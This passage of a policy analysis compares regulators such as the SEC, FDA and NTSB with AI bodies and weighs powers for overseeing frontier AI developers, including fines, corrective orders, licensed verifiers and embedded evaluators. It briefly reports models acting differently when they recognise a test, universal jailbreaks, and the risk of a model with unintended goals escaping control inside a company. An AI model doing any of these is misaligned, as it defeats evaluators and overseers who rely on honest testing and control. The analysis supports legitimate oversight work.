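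On the day Trahan released her revisions, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a further bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Beyer had already joined Trahan in September in pressing House leaders to act, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) records, so the two groups might well combine their bills. Until the SAFE AI Act has a legal text, its powers are too uncertain to set beside the others:

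| Power | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Where other proposals differ |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Incident reports, verifiers' reports and the material behind them | Trahan's revisions guarantee evaluators' access |
| Test a model | Licensed verifiers, which the developer hires | Trahan: the government assigns them. Cantwell: government experts also take part. Anthropic: no licence needed |
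| Make rules | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and rules for verifiers | Cantwell: NIST sets safety standards for the models |
| Issue corrective orders | Only in an emergency, by the commerce secretary | Trahan: corrective orders as well. Anthropic: a court must agree before the government can block a model |
| Fine | Through the courts, up to $1 million a day for most violations | |
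| Approve before release | Nobody | Cantwell: an independent audit must come first |

### The new Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and that the bill had gone no further by September 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will die and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. That would give Trahan an opportunity to replace the July text with her revised one.

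Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress. Cantwell would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee, where she could hold hearings on her framework and decide which bills get a vote. Trahan will be in the majority on the House committee mainly responsible for her bill. This puts both in a much stronger position than when they published their proposals, and makes a bill with tougher standards and more room for state laws more likely to reach a vote.

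It would still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The July bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and it isn't clear whether the Republicans would accept corrective orders, assigned verifiers and stronger state laws. Trahan may have to give up some of those changes to keep the Republican sponsors.

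## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Legal power, skilled staff and results have not gone together as neatly as one might expect. Australia's institute has too short a record to judge, but the other bodies compare as follows:

| Body | Strongest power | Capture | Expertise | Litigation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Publish findings | Needs developers' goodwill | Over 100 technical specialists | None | Developers fix flaws voluntarily |
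| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Publish findings | Needs developers' goodwill | Up to $10 million a year | None | None; other officials restrict models |
| South Korea's institute | Publish findings | Not shown | Opened with eight staff | None | None; the ministry can fine about $20,000 |
| EU AI Office | Withdraw a model or fine, through the Commission | Not shown; exposed to US pressure | About 40 safety staff | None known | Questioned over 30 companies; no fines |
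| SEC | Penalties, through a court for fraud | Connected companies fared better | Missed Madoff | Lost on its reasoning and on penalties | Cases fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 |
| FCC | Revoke a licence | Protected AT&T from a rival device | Good on auctions | Lost three of five net neutrality cases; won on fines | Robocall fines almost all unpaid |
| FDA | Refuse approval | Very close to Biogen over Aduhelm | Deep, but lost staff in 2025 | Wins on drugs; lost on tobacco and laboratory tests | Sarepta gave way in three days |
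| FDA advisory committees | Vote when asked | Members' conflicts did not predict disagreement | Outside specialists | None | FDA usually follows the vote |
| European Medicines Agency | Give an opinion that applicants need | Not shown | Experts from national regulators | None known | Opinion on lecanemab prevailed |
| NTSB | Compel evidence | Companies help with investigations | Its own investigators | Little | 82% of closed recommendations adopted |

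### Capture and the need for access

The best evidence of undue influence comes from the SEC, the FCC and the FDA. This is roughly what Stigler would expect, since they have the most to give an industry, but they are also the oldest and most studied bodies in the table. The AI institutes can offer companies few favours but need something from them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, explains that an evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason to avoid findings that might cost it access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that relying on goodwill exposes evaluators to capture. Neither paper gives an example, and there seems to be no documented case of an institute or private evaluator softening its criticism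 to keep access.

That is weak reassurance, because such a case would be hard to detect. Developers and private evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. Nobody in Britain has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to give the institute a model, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

There is some evidence against the theory. METR, a nonprofit that relies on developers for access, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026. METR (2026) did not "think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticised the size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Five months later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like that of employees. METR evidently did not lose its role by criticising the report. But Anthropic had just promised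 stronger outside assessment, so dropping a well-known critic would have looked bad, and a less prominent evaluator might be more likely to lose access.

The British institute's record is harder to interpret. It published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic had already called the model too dangerous to release, so a worrying result would hardly have embarrassed it. The institute has mostly shared its results with the government and the companies. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that one leading system took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. It named neither system, so a customer couldn't tell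 which to avoid. Withholding the names benefits the developers, but it also keeps attackers from learning which system is weaker.

Developers have influenced evaluators more openly through contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had endorsed editorial independence. The companies feared losing trade secrets, but judging a model's risk may require the same information. Anthropic eventually agreed that it could not veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. This would remove one conflict of interest, but evaluators would still need the company to give them access.

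Auditors' dependence on their clients' money has distorted audits elsewhere, as it did in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Enron paid its auditor $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that small auditors may feel even more pressure, because one large client can provide much of their income. An AI institute on a government budget doesn't have this problem, but it deals with so few developers that losing one would badly damage its work.

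If an institute softened a report without being asked, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because the company would have done nothing to bring it about, but the public would be just as badly informed. The NTSB is also advisory, but it avoids most of this danger because it can compel companies to hand over evidence.

Some new state laws on private verifiers only partly deal with the problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 under which the state will recognise qualified verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois will require the largest developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, so they will at least have to give an outside auditor access.

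In the one well-documented loss of access, in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to a White House request, with no known connection to criticism. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. So far, pressure from a foreign government has been a more visible threat to the institute's access than developers' reactions to criticism.

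### Does legal power attract experts?

Legal power is of little use to a regulator that doesn't understand the product. The SEC could have demanded the records that would have exposed Madoff, but its staff didn't ask the right people. The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify aircraft before they fly, but it delegated so much of the work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. Expertise can also fail without enough power, as when the FDA's scientists wanted a warning on Vioxx in 2000 and had to negotiate with Merck until 2002.

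It is less clear whether power helps to recruit experts. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, give a theoretical reason to think it does. In their model, learning a subject takes effort, and only some officials care about policy. If the legislature lets officials make real decisions, those who care have a reason to learn, because knowledge helps them get the results they want. The others gain nothing from learning, so they don't bother. Secure jobs help too. But Gailmard and Patty conclude that the experts who stay will have strong political preferences, so a legislature can't expect officials who are both expert and neutral.

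The British institute has the most technical staff of the AI bodies in the table, despite having no legal power. Its staff can see their work lead developers to change safeguards, which may attract the same sort of person as legal power does. Money also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the institute's funding at £66 million a year, several times the American center's. The EU AI Office has far more power and fewer testers, but it could not use most of its powers until August 2026, and it has to follow the Commission's pay scales. We can't separate the effects of power and pay using these cases.

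Gailmard and Patty also assume that what officials learn is useful mainly in government, but a tester of frontier models can take their skills to a developer. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled this difference and found that an agency needs quite different pay and promotion rules to keep experts whose skills private employers value.

Competition authorities, which police mergers and cartels, provide a broader test. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016), by Koop and Hanretty, compared the competition authorities of 30 rich countries from 2005 to 2014. It measured quality by the annual star ratings in *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication. Authorities with more staff and wider powers had higher ratings, even after controlling for the general effectiveness of each country's government. These powers included opening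 investigations, fining companies and making binding rules. Authorities with more formal independence from politicians also had higher ratings, but duties to report to politicians were not associated with higher ratings.

This supports the view that power and staff both matter, but *Global Competition Review* gives more credit to authorities that act as enforcers than to those that concentrate on market studies and advocacy. An authority with few powers would therefore struggle to earn a high rating however good its analysis was. The ratings also rely heavily on lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities, and only about one in seven of the experts on the publication's list replied.

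Formal independence is a poor guide to how any particular agency performs. Germany's cartel office earned five stars with less formal independence than most, while Mexico's earned only three after a reform gave it the most independence in the sample. Gilardi and Maggetti (*The independence of regulatory authorities*, 2010) conclude that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for real independence from politicians or industry. Jordana and Rosas (*Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, 2014) studied banking regulators in 81 countries and found that the benefits of independence depended largely on a country's politics. Carrigan and Poole (2015) add that independence encourages staff to build deeper expertise but can make capture more likely, because politicians watch the agency less closely.

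The US Federal Trade Commission also reached five stars, and its commissioners had strong legal protection from removal. *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection in June 2026. Any change in the quality of the agency's work over the next few years may be better evidence than comparisons between countries, although a new president could change much else at the same time.

Political control may also affect who stays at an agency. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which a president who makes policy from the White House discourages officials who care about policy, and some resign. Moderates are the most likely to leave, because officials with extreme views will wait for a president they agree with. After several changes of government, the agency is left with extremists and people who do little. These results come from the model, not from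 a count of resignations. The FDA's staff losses in 2025 don't test it well, because the administration eliminated thousands of the posts itself.

### Why regulators lose in court

Unclear statutes have done the most lasting damage. The FCC lost on net neutrality in 2010, 2014 and 2025 because judges found that the laws it cited didn't give it the power it claimed. The FDA lost over tobacco and laboratory tests for the same reason. Once a court has ruled that an agency lacks a power, usually only the legislature can grant it. Congress took nine years to do so for tobacco and has not done so for broadband. The FDA does much better with ordinary drugs, which its statute clearly covers.

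An agency can fix a procedural mistake more easily than it can overcome a court's reading of a statute. In *Business Roundtable*, the court rejected only the economic reasoning behind the SEC's rule on board elections, so the agency could have redone the analysis, and a better one might have saved the rule. Better analysis couldn't have saved net neutrality, because the court read the statute differently from the FCC.

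American agencies have also gone to court over who may impose a fine. The SEC lost in *Jarkesy* and the FCC won in 2026, mainly because only the SEC could collect its penalties without a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service notes Justice Sotomayor's warning in *Jarkesy* that more than 200 statutes could be in doubt. At least eleven other statutes work like the FCC's, according to a brief in the FCC case, and are probably safer.

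The Congressional Research Service also describes a compromise that some members of Congress have proposed, which would let the accused company choose between the agency's own judge and a federal court with a jury. A company might prefer the agency because it is quicker and cheaper. The FCC ruling gives this idea some support, but a company that wanted to delay could always choose the court.

### Who has to sue

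Fines depend more on the courts than the other main sanctions do. The FCC can't collect a fine from a company that refuses to pay until the Justice Department sues and wins. The SEC needs a court or a settlement to get a penalty for fraud. The European Commission can impose a fine itself, but its dispute with Intel over one lasted 15 years, and Intel won.

When a corrective order takes effect at once, the company has to sue to overturn it and loses sales while it waits. If a model earns $5 million a day and a court takes 60 days to overturn the order, the company loses $300 million even though it wins. In the earlier FCC example, the government had a 40% chance of collecting a fine from a company that refused to pay. At those odds, a fine would have to be $750 million to cost the company as much on average. This helps explain why Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 letter within hours. A mistaken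 order can also do as much damage as a justified one.

Refusing approval depends least on the courts. The product is not yet on sale, so the FDA can withhold approval, and a company that sues has to persuade a judge that the refusal was unlawful. But the FDA loses much of this advantage once it approves a drug, as it found with the unfinished safety study of Tavneos.

Informal requests seem to work best when the regulator has a power it can use without going to court. Sarepta and OpenAI both complied with requests from officials who could have immediately imposed something worse. The NTSB has no such power. Its advice on the Washington helicopter route was followed quickly, but its advice on train control took decades.

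There is less evidence on corrective orders than on fines. The Commission has not used its power to withdraw a model, and the letter to Anthropic was an export control adapted to another purpose. The FDA has been able to order label changes since 2007, but it hasn't clearly become quicker to act. An order takes effect quickly once the regulator issues it, but someone first has to notice the problem and decide to act.

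### Limits of the comparison

Regulators' failures are much better documented than their successes. Kotz investigated why the SEC missed Madoff, but there are no similar inquiries into frauds that were deterred by the fear of an examination. The evidence on advisory bodies may be biased in their favor, since the NTSB calculates its own success rate and much of what is known about the British institute's influence comes from the developers it tests. Comparing the cases may therefore make regulators with enforcement powers look worse than they are and advisory bodies look better than they are.

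Legislatures also don't grant powers at random. Congress gave the FDA its approval power after one drug disaster and strengthened it after another. Public alarm over those disasters may also have brought the agency money, good recruits and cautious leaders, so the power itself can't be credited with all of the agency's later performance.

Most of the long-established regulators are American, and some of their problems come from the US Constitution. The rulings on juries and on dismissing commissioners don't bind Britain or the EU. Koop and Hanretty's study covers many more countries, but only rich democracies and one kind of regulator.

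The AI bodies are so new that a clean record means very little. The British institute is three years old, and the Commission gained the power to fine model developers four months ago. The SEC's handling of Madoff would have looked like a success for 16 years after the first complaint.

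## Which powers suit the oversight of model developers

The older regulators mostly oversee products that change slowly and can be recalled if they prove dangerous. Neither is true of many frontier models, so a power that works well on drugs or telephones may have little effect on AI.

### How models differ from older products

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 15 weeks later. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug within ten months, and the drug then stays the same while it is on sale. An AI regulator that took ten months would often be approving models their developers had already replaced. The problem may be getting worse. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds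 that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, called the lag between laboratories and governments the "pacing" problem. They proposed that governments set the goals and let private firms invent the methods of regulation, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would do. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how AI developers are regulated, but the lag is real and is another reason for a statute to let the regulator update technical thresholds.

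Drug companies can agree with the FDA beforehand what trial result would count as success, but nobody has agreed what a frontier model must score to be safe enough. Developers set their own thresholds, but even these are hard to apply. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator that stopped a release on such finely balanced evidence could easily lose in court.

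Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which drugs can't do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that showed this effect. A good result in a model test is therefore weaker evidence than a good result in a drug trial, even if the testers make no mistakes.

Some of the danger comes before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also warns that a model with unintended goals could escape control inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. The FDA is a useful precedent because it has power over human trials years before a drug goes on sale. The equivalent for AI would be power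 over training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not give the Commission.

A model can be hard to recall after release. FDA staff recovered nearly all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, but anyone with one remaining copy of an open-weight model can make any number of others. Theft has much the same effect. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, points out that someone who steals the weights has in effect trained the model without paying for it. An order to withdraw a model does little in either case, so the argument for approval before release is strongest for open-weight models. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) judged that open release had so far been good for research and innovation, and that restrictions would need strong evidence.

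Governments and businesses also depend on the same few developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, compares these developers to the largest banks, because a fault in one widely used model could affect many companies at once. This dependence is a reason to regulate developers directly, but it makes the toughest sanctions harder to use. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, hospitals and banks that used it to find flaws in their software would have lost it too. An AI regulator would therefore need intermediate powers, such as restricting one feature or one group of users.

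### Drug-style approval for frontier models

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who attributed the FDA's power to its reputation, has also asked whether its methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They identify four ways in which frontier AI fits this system poorly.

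To approve a product, a regulator has to be able to define it. A drug application covers a particular substance, dose and use, but a developer can update a model after release, and a customer can connect it to new tools that change what it can do. The regulator also needs to know roughly what harms are possible and how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell describe the harms from AI as deeply uncertain, meaning that nobody can reliably estimate their probability. Trials work best when the people at risk are the people taking the drug, whereas harm from a model can spread to others. Approval also works best when one company is responsible for the product, but in AI, developers, cloud companies and businesses that adapt models share the work.

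Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval. They thought that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation first, and that better tests would help with some of these problems.

*Certified Safe*, from the same year, is more hopeful. It argues that only a few models are expensive enough to be dangerous, that developers build them in fairly standard stages, and that approval would make companies reveal what they know. It bases its proposal mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would apply before training and explain its security measures and how capable it expected the model to become. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. Afterwards, the developer would run the tests, the regulator would check the results, and a permit would set the conditions of release.

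This partly solves the problem of pass marks, because the regulator could write them for one model at a time. But it lets the developer help set the tests it must pass. *Certified Safe* itself lists the choice of requirements, the lack of reliable tests and unauthorised internal use among the main obstacles. Its aviation evidence is also out of date, because its figure of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 predates the 2025 collision near Washington.

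Some of the problems Carpenter and Ezell described have become easier to solve since 2024. Laws now define frontier models by the computing power used in training, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that this definition works less well for models that improve by reasoning longer during use. The break-ins of 2026 gave regulators incidents to study, but they also confirmed that a model can harm people who never chose to use it. Governments have also shown that a review need not take ten months. The June 2026 executive order allows up to 30 days, and OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by only 13 days. But those arrangements were voluntary, and the public has seen no standard that a model had to meet.

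The trade-off that applied to drugs, *q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B* × *t*, also helps show when a short review of AI models would be worthwhile. Suppose that one model in 100 is catastrophically dangerous, that review catches it, and that each of the others brings $500 million of benefits a month. A one-month review is then justified if the catastrophe would cost more than about $50 billion, as a very bad cyberattack or an engineered epidemic could. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, that threshold roughly doubles. Approval therefore looks most defensible for specific dangers that testers already know how to measure, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than as a general certificate of safety, which no existing test could support.

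### Should the tester also enforce?

The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute in law without giving it enforcement powers. It compared the safety institute to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, technical bodies that industry respects and that don't regulate it. The safety institute would publish whether developers were complying. Until Parliament created a regulator, ministers could impose penalties based on those findings, though the paper warned that this might politicise enforcement. Staff from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Scale AI contributed to the paper. According to an editor's note, contributors don't necessarily agree with all of it, but companies have an obvious reason to prefer a tester that can't fine them.

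ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes to make the institute the regulator. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, data centres would need one to run above a certain speed, and businesses would need one to build applications on a licensed model. A board could order a model shut down. The data centre threshold is low, because a centre running exactly at it would take more than three years to train a model of 10^25 operations. The licence would therefore cover many operators that could not build a frontier model alone.

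ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving other AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so the ban would now stop much of a frontier developer's ordinary work. This makes the ban more valuable if ControlAI is right about the danger, but also much harder to pass in Parliament.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* takes a middle position, in which an independent regulator would enforce three broad duties: not to impose intolerable risks on society, to protect models from theft, and to share relevant information. The paper leans towards keeping the institute as a separate source of expertise inside government, like the National Cyber Security Centre. The Commons committee's proposal of November 2026 would also leave the final decision to someone other than the testers.

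The best argument for separating testing from enforcement is that it encourages frankness. An engineer might tell a tester about a strange, unreported result, but would probably call a lawyer first if the tester could open an enforcement case. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of damages lawsuits for a similar reason.

ControlAI could answer that the institute had no enforcement powers in September 2026 and lost its early access anyway. It could also point to the FDA, which handles both evaluation and enforcement and gets its data because companies need its approval. And an enforcer can ignore a separate tester, as the Commerce Department was free to do when it restricted Fable 5.

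A supporter of the middle position would say that broad duties can stay relevant through several generations of models, while detailed rules might be out of date in a year. But "intolerable" is a vague basis for a fine, so the regulator would have to publish guidance on what it meant. The regulator would also need some experts of its own to understand the institute's findings.

Separating testing from enforcement seems the better choice if testers have a legal right of access and the enforcer has to answer them publicly. The US transportation secretary gets 90 days to answer the NTSB. An AI enforcer would need to answer within days, because a developer may replace its model after 15 weeks.

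### A fine of 3% of turnover

Suppose a developer has revenue of $30 billion a year. The EU's limit of 3% would allow a fine of up to $900 million. By skipping a required assessment, the company could release a model a month early and make $500 million of extra sales, of which $250 million would be profit. The fine deters only if

*p* × $900 million > $250 million

so the chance of a fine that survives appeal has to be more than 28%. In the first section's example it was 20%, which would make the expected fine $180 million and the breach profitable. With the better testers and lawyers in that example, the chance rose to about 43%. The expected fine would then be $389 million, enough to deter.

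The profit from a month's lead is a guess, and it could be much larger if customers who switch to the new model stay with it:

| Profit from releasing a month early | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 11% |
| $250 million | 28% |
| $500 million | 56% |
| $1 billion | Even a certain fine is too small |

The company's size makes little difference, because the fine and the profit both tend to grow with revenue. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of sales, so it can't deter an early release that earns more profit than that. Fast growth weakens the deterrent, since the AI Act counts the previous year's turnover. If the company's revenue had just doubled to $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $450 million, and the chance of a fine needed to deter the release would rise from 28% to 56%.

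A corrective order can make a fine deter breaches even if the regulator is no more likely to impose it. Suppose the regulator notices half of all breaches, as in the original example, and can take the model off the market on the tenth day. The company then keeps about $83 million when the regulator notices and $250 million when it doesn't, or $167 million on average. The expected fine of $180 million is just enough to deter that. This assumes that the order takes effect at once and no court suspends it.

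Orders also work on companies that don't think they are breaking the law. The threat of a fine won't deter a developer that believes its model is safe, but an order still stops the model. If the model causes $20 million of damage a day to outsiders, stopping it after 10 days instead of 30 prevents $400 million of damage. A fine three years later prevents none of it, though it may deter the next company.

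The Tony Blair Institute doubted that fines do much to change companies' behaviour and thought Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide. The second point is stronger, since attackers abroad would still have a model that was blocked only in Britain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Without a legal right of access, outsiders need a contract to get into AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. METR already had staff at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for 11 weeks from 12 August, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free.

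Anthropic promised not to veto METR's conclusions and seems to have kept its word. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that might help other developers move faster. That is plausible, because the subject was how Anthropic speeds up its own research, which competitors would want to know. A report on safeguards might need fewer redactions. Still, readers got METR's main conclusions about risk but could not check most of the reasons for them.

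OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
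|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with access | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Non-public information | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
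| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | The conditions and limitations of its work | What it requested and what OpenAI refused |

The term that stops Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models is the most worrying, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during internal testing. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, which is better than leaving them with the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. But the agreement doesn't guarantee that any government will see the findings.

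The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. He also gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily, but because the access was voluntary, nobody could hold the company to the original promise.

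These evaluators depend less on the companies they assess for money than the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times the American center's annual budget. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in 2027 and haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating the next assessment at about the time it writes up the pilot.

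Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on companies' decisions. None of the contract terms the evaluators have described obliges a company to act on a finding. A statute could keep the deep access that is the best feature of these contracts and let a public body decide what to redact. That body could read the whole report, withhold whatever would help attackers or competitors, and use the rest as grounds for an order.

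### Industry influence over AI policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues, including Ezell, interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that companies would use their influence to get no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine information management. Heavily redacting an evaluator's report could have the same effect as information management, even if the company has good reasons for it.

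Stigler expected industries to seek regulation that would protect them from competitors, and the experts mostly feared the opposite. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives their view some support, observing that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of asking for new barriers. But it opposes a central AI regulator, partly because the companies might later capture it. It also points out that AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and others, who could pressure a regulator too. An AI regulator might therefore have to resist both developers who want weak rules and professions that want to keep AI out of their work.

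*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than the regulator, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. These conditions are a reason to expect capture, but they wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving it. Seventeen interviews wouldn't meet it either, because they record what informed people believe.

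### Fees, pay and publication

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding, and stronger rules on transparency and ethics. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of safety testing. A levy could be small, since about 0.1% of the revenue of three developers earning $30 billion each could cover the £66 million a year for Britain's AI safety institute.

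The FDA's experience suggests that a levy should not depend on what the regulator decides, and that regular negotiations over it give companies influence. An AI levy would also have very few payers. If one of those three companies left the British market, the institute would lose a third of its income. Parliament could limit both risks by fixing the rate in law and letting the institute build up a reserve.

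Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they join a company they oversaw, are better at protecting secrets than at preventing favours. After a year, most of what a tester knew about a developer's unreleased models would be worthless. But the tester's skills would also be out of date, so good candidates might refuse the job. A shorter period on full pay would be a reasonable compromise, though it would still do little to stop testers from favouring a developer they hope to join eventually.

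Special pay scales would probably help more, because they give people less reason to leave. If a government paid each of 100 testers $300,000 a year above its normal rates, it would spend an extra $30 million a year, about an eighth of the profit from the early release in the example above. The government still couldn't match the companies' best offers, and other civil servants might resent the exception.

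Publication is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it protects against pressure from governments as well as companies. An institute could keep a public log of every model it asked for, who refused or delayed access, and for how long, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Transluce already plans to report which of its requests OpenAI declines. If the British institute had kept such a log in September 2026, Parliament would not have had to rely on Politico to learn that the institute had lost access.
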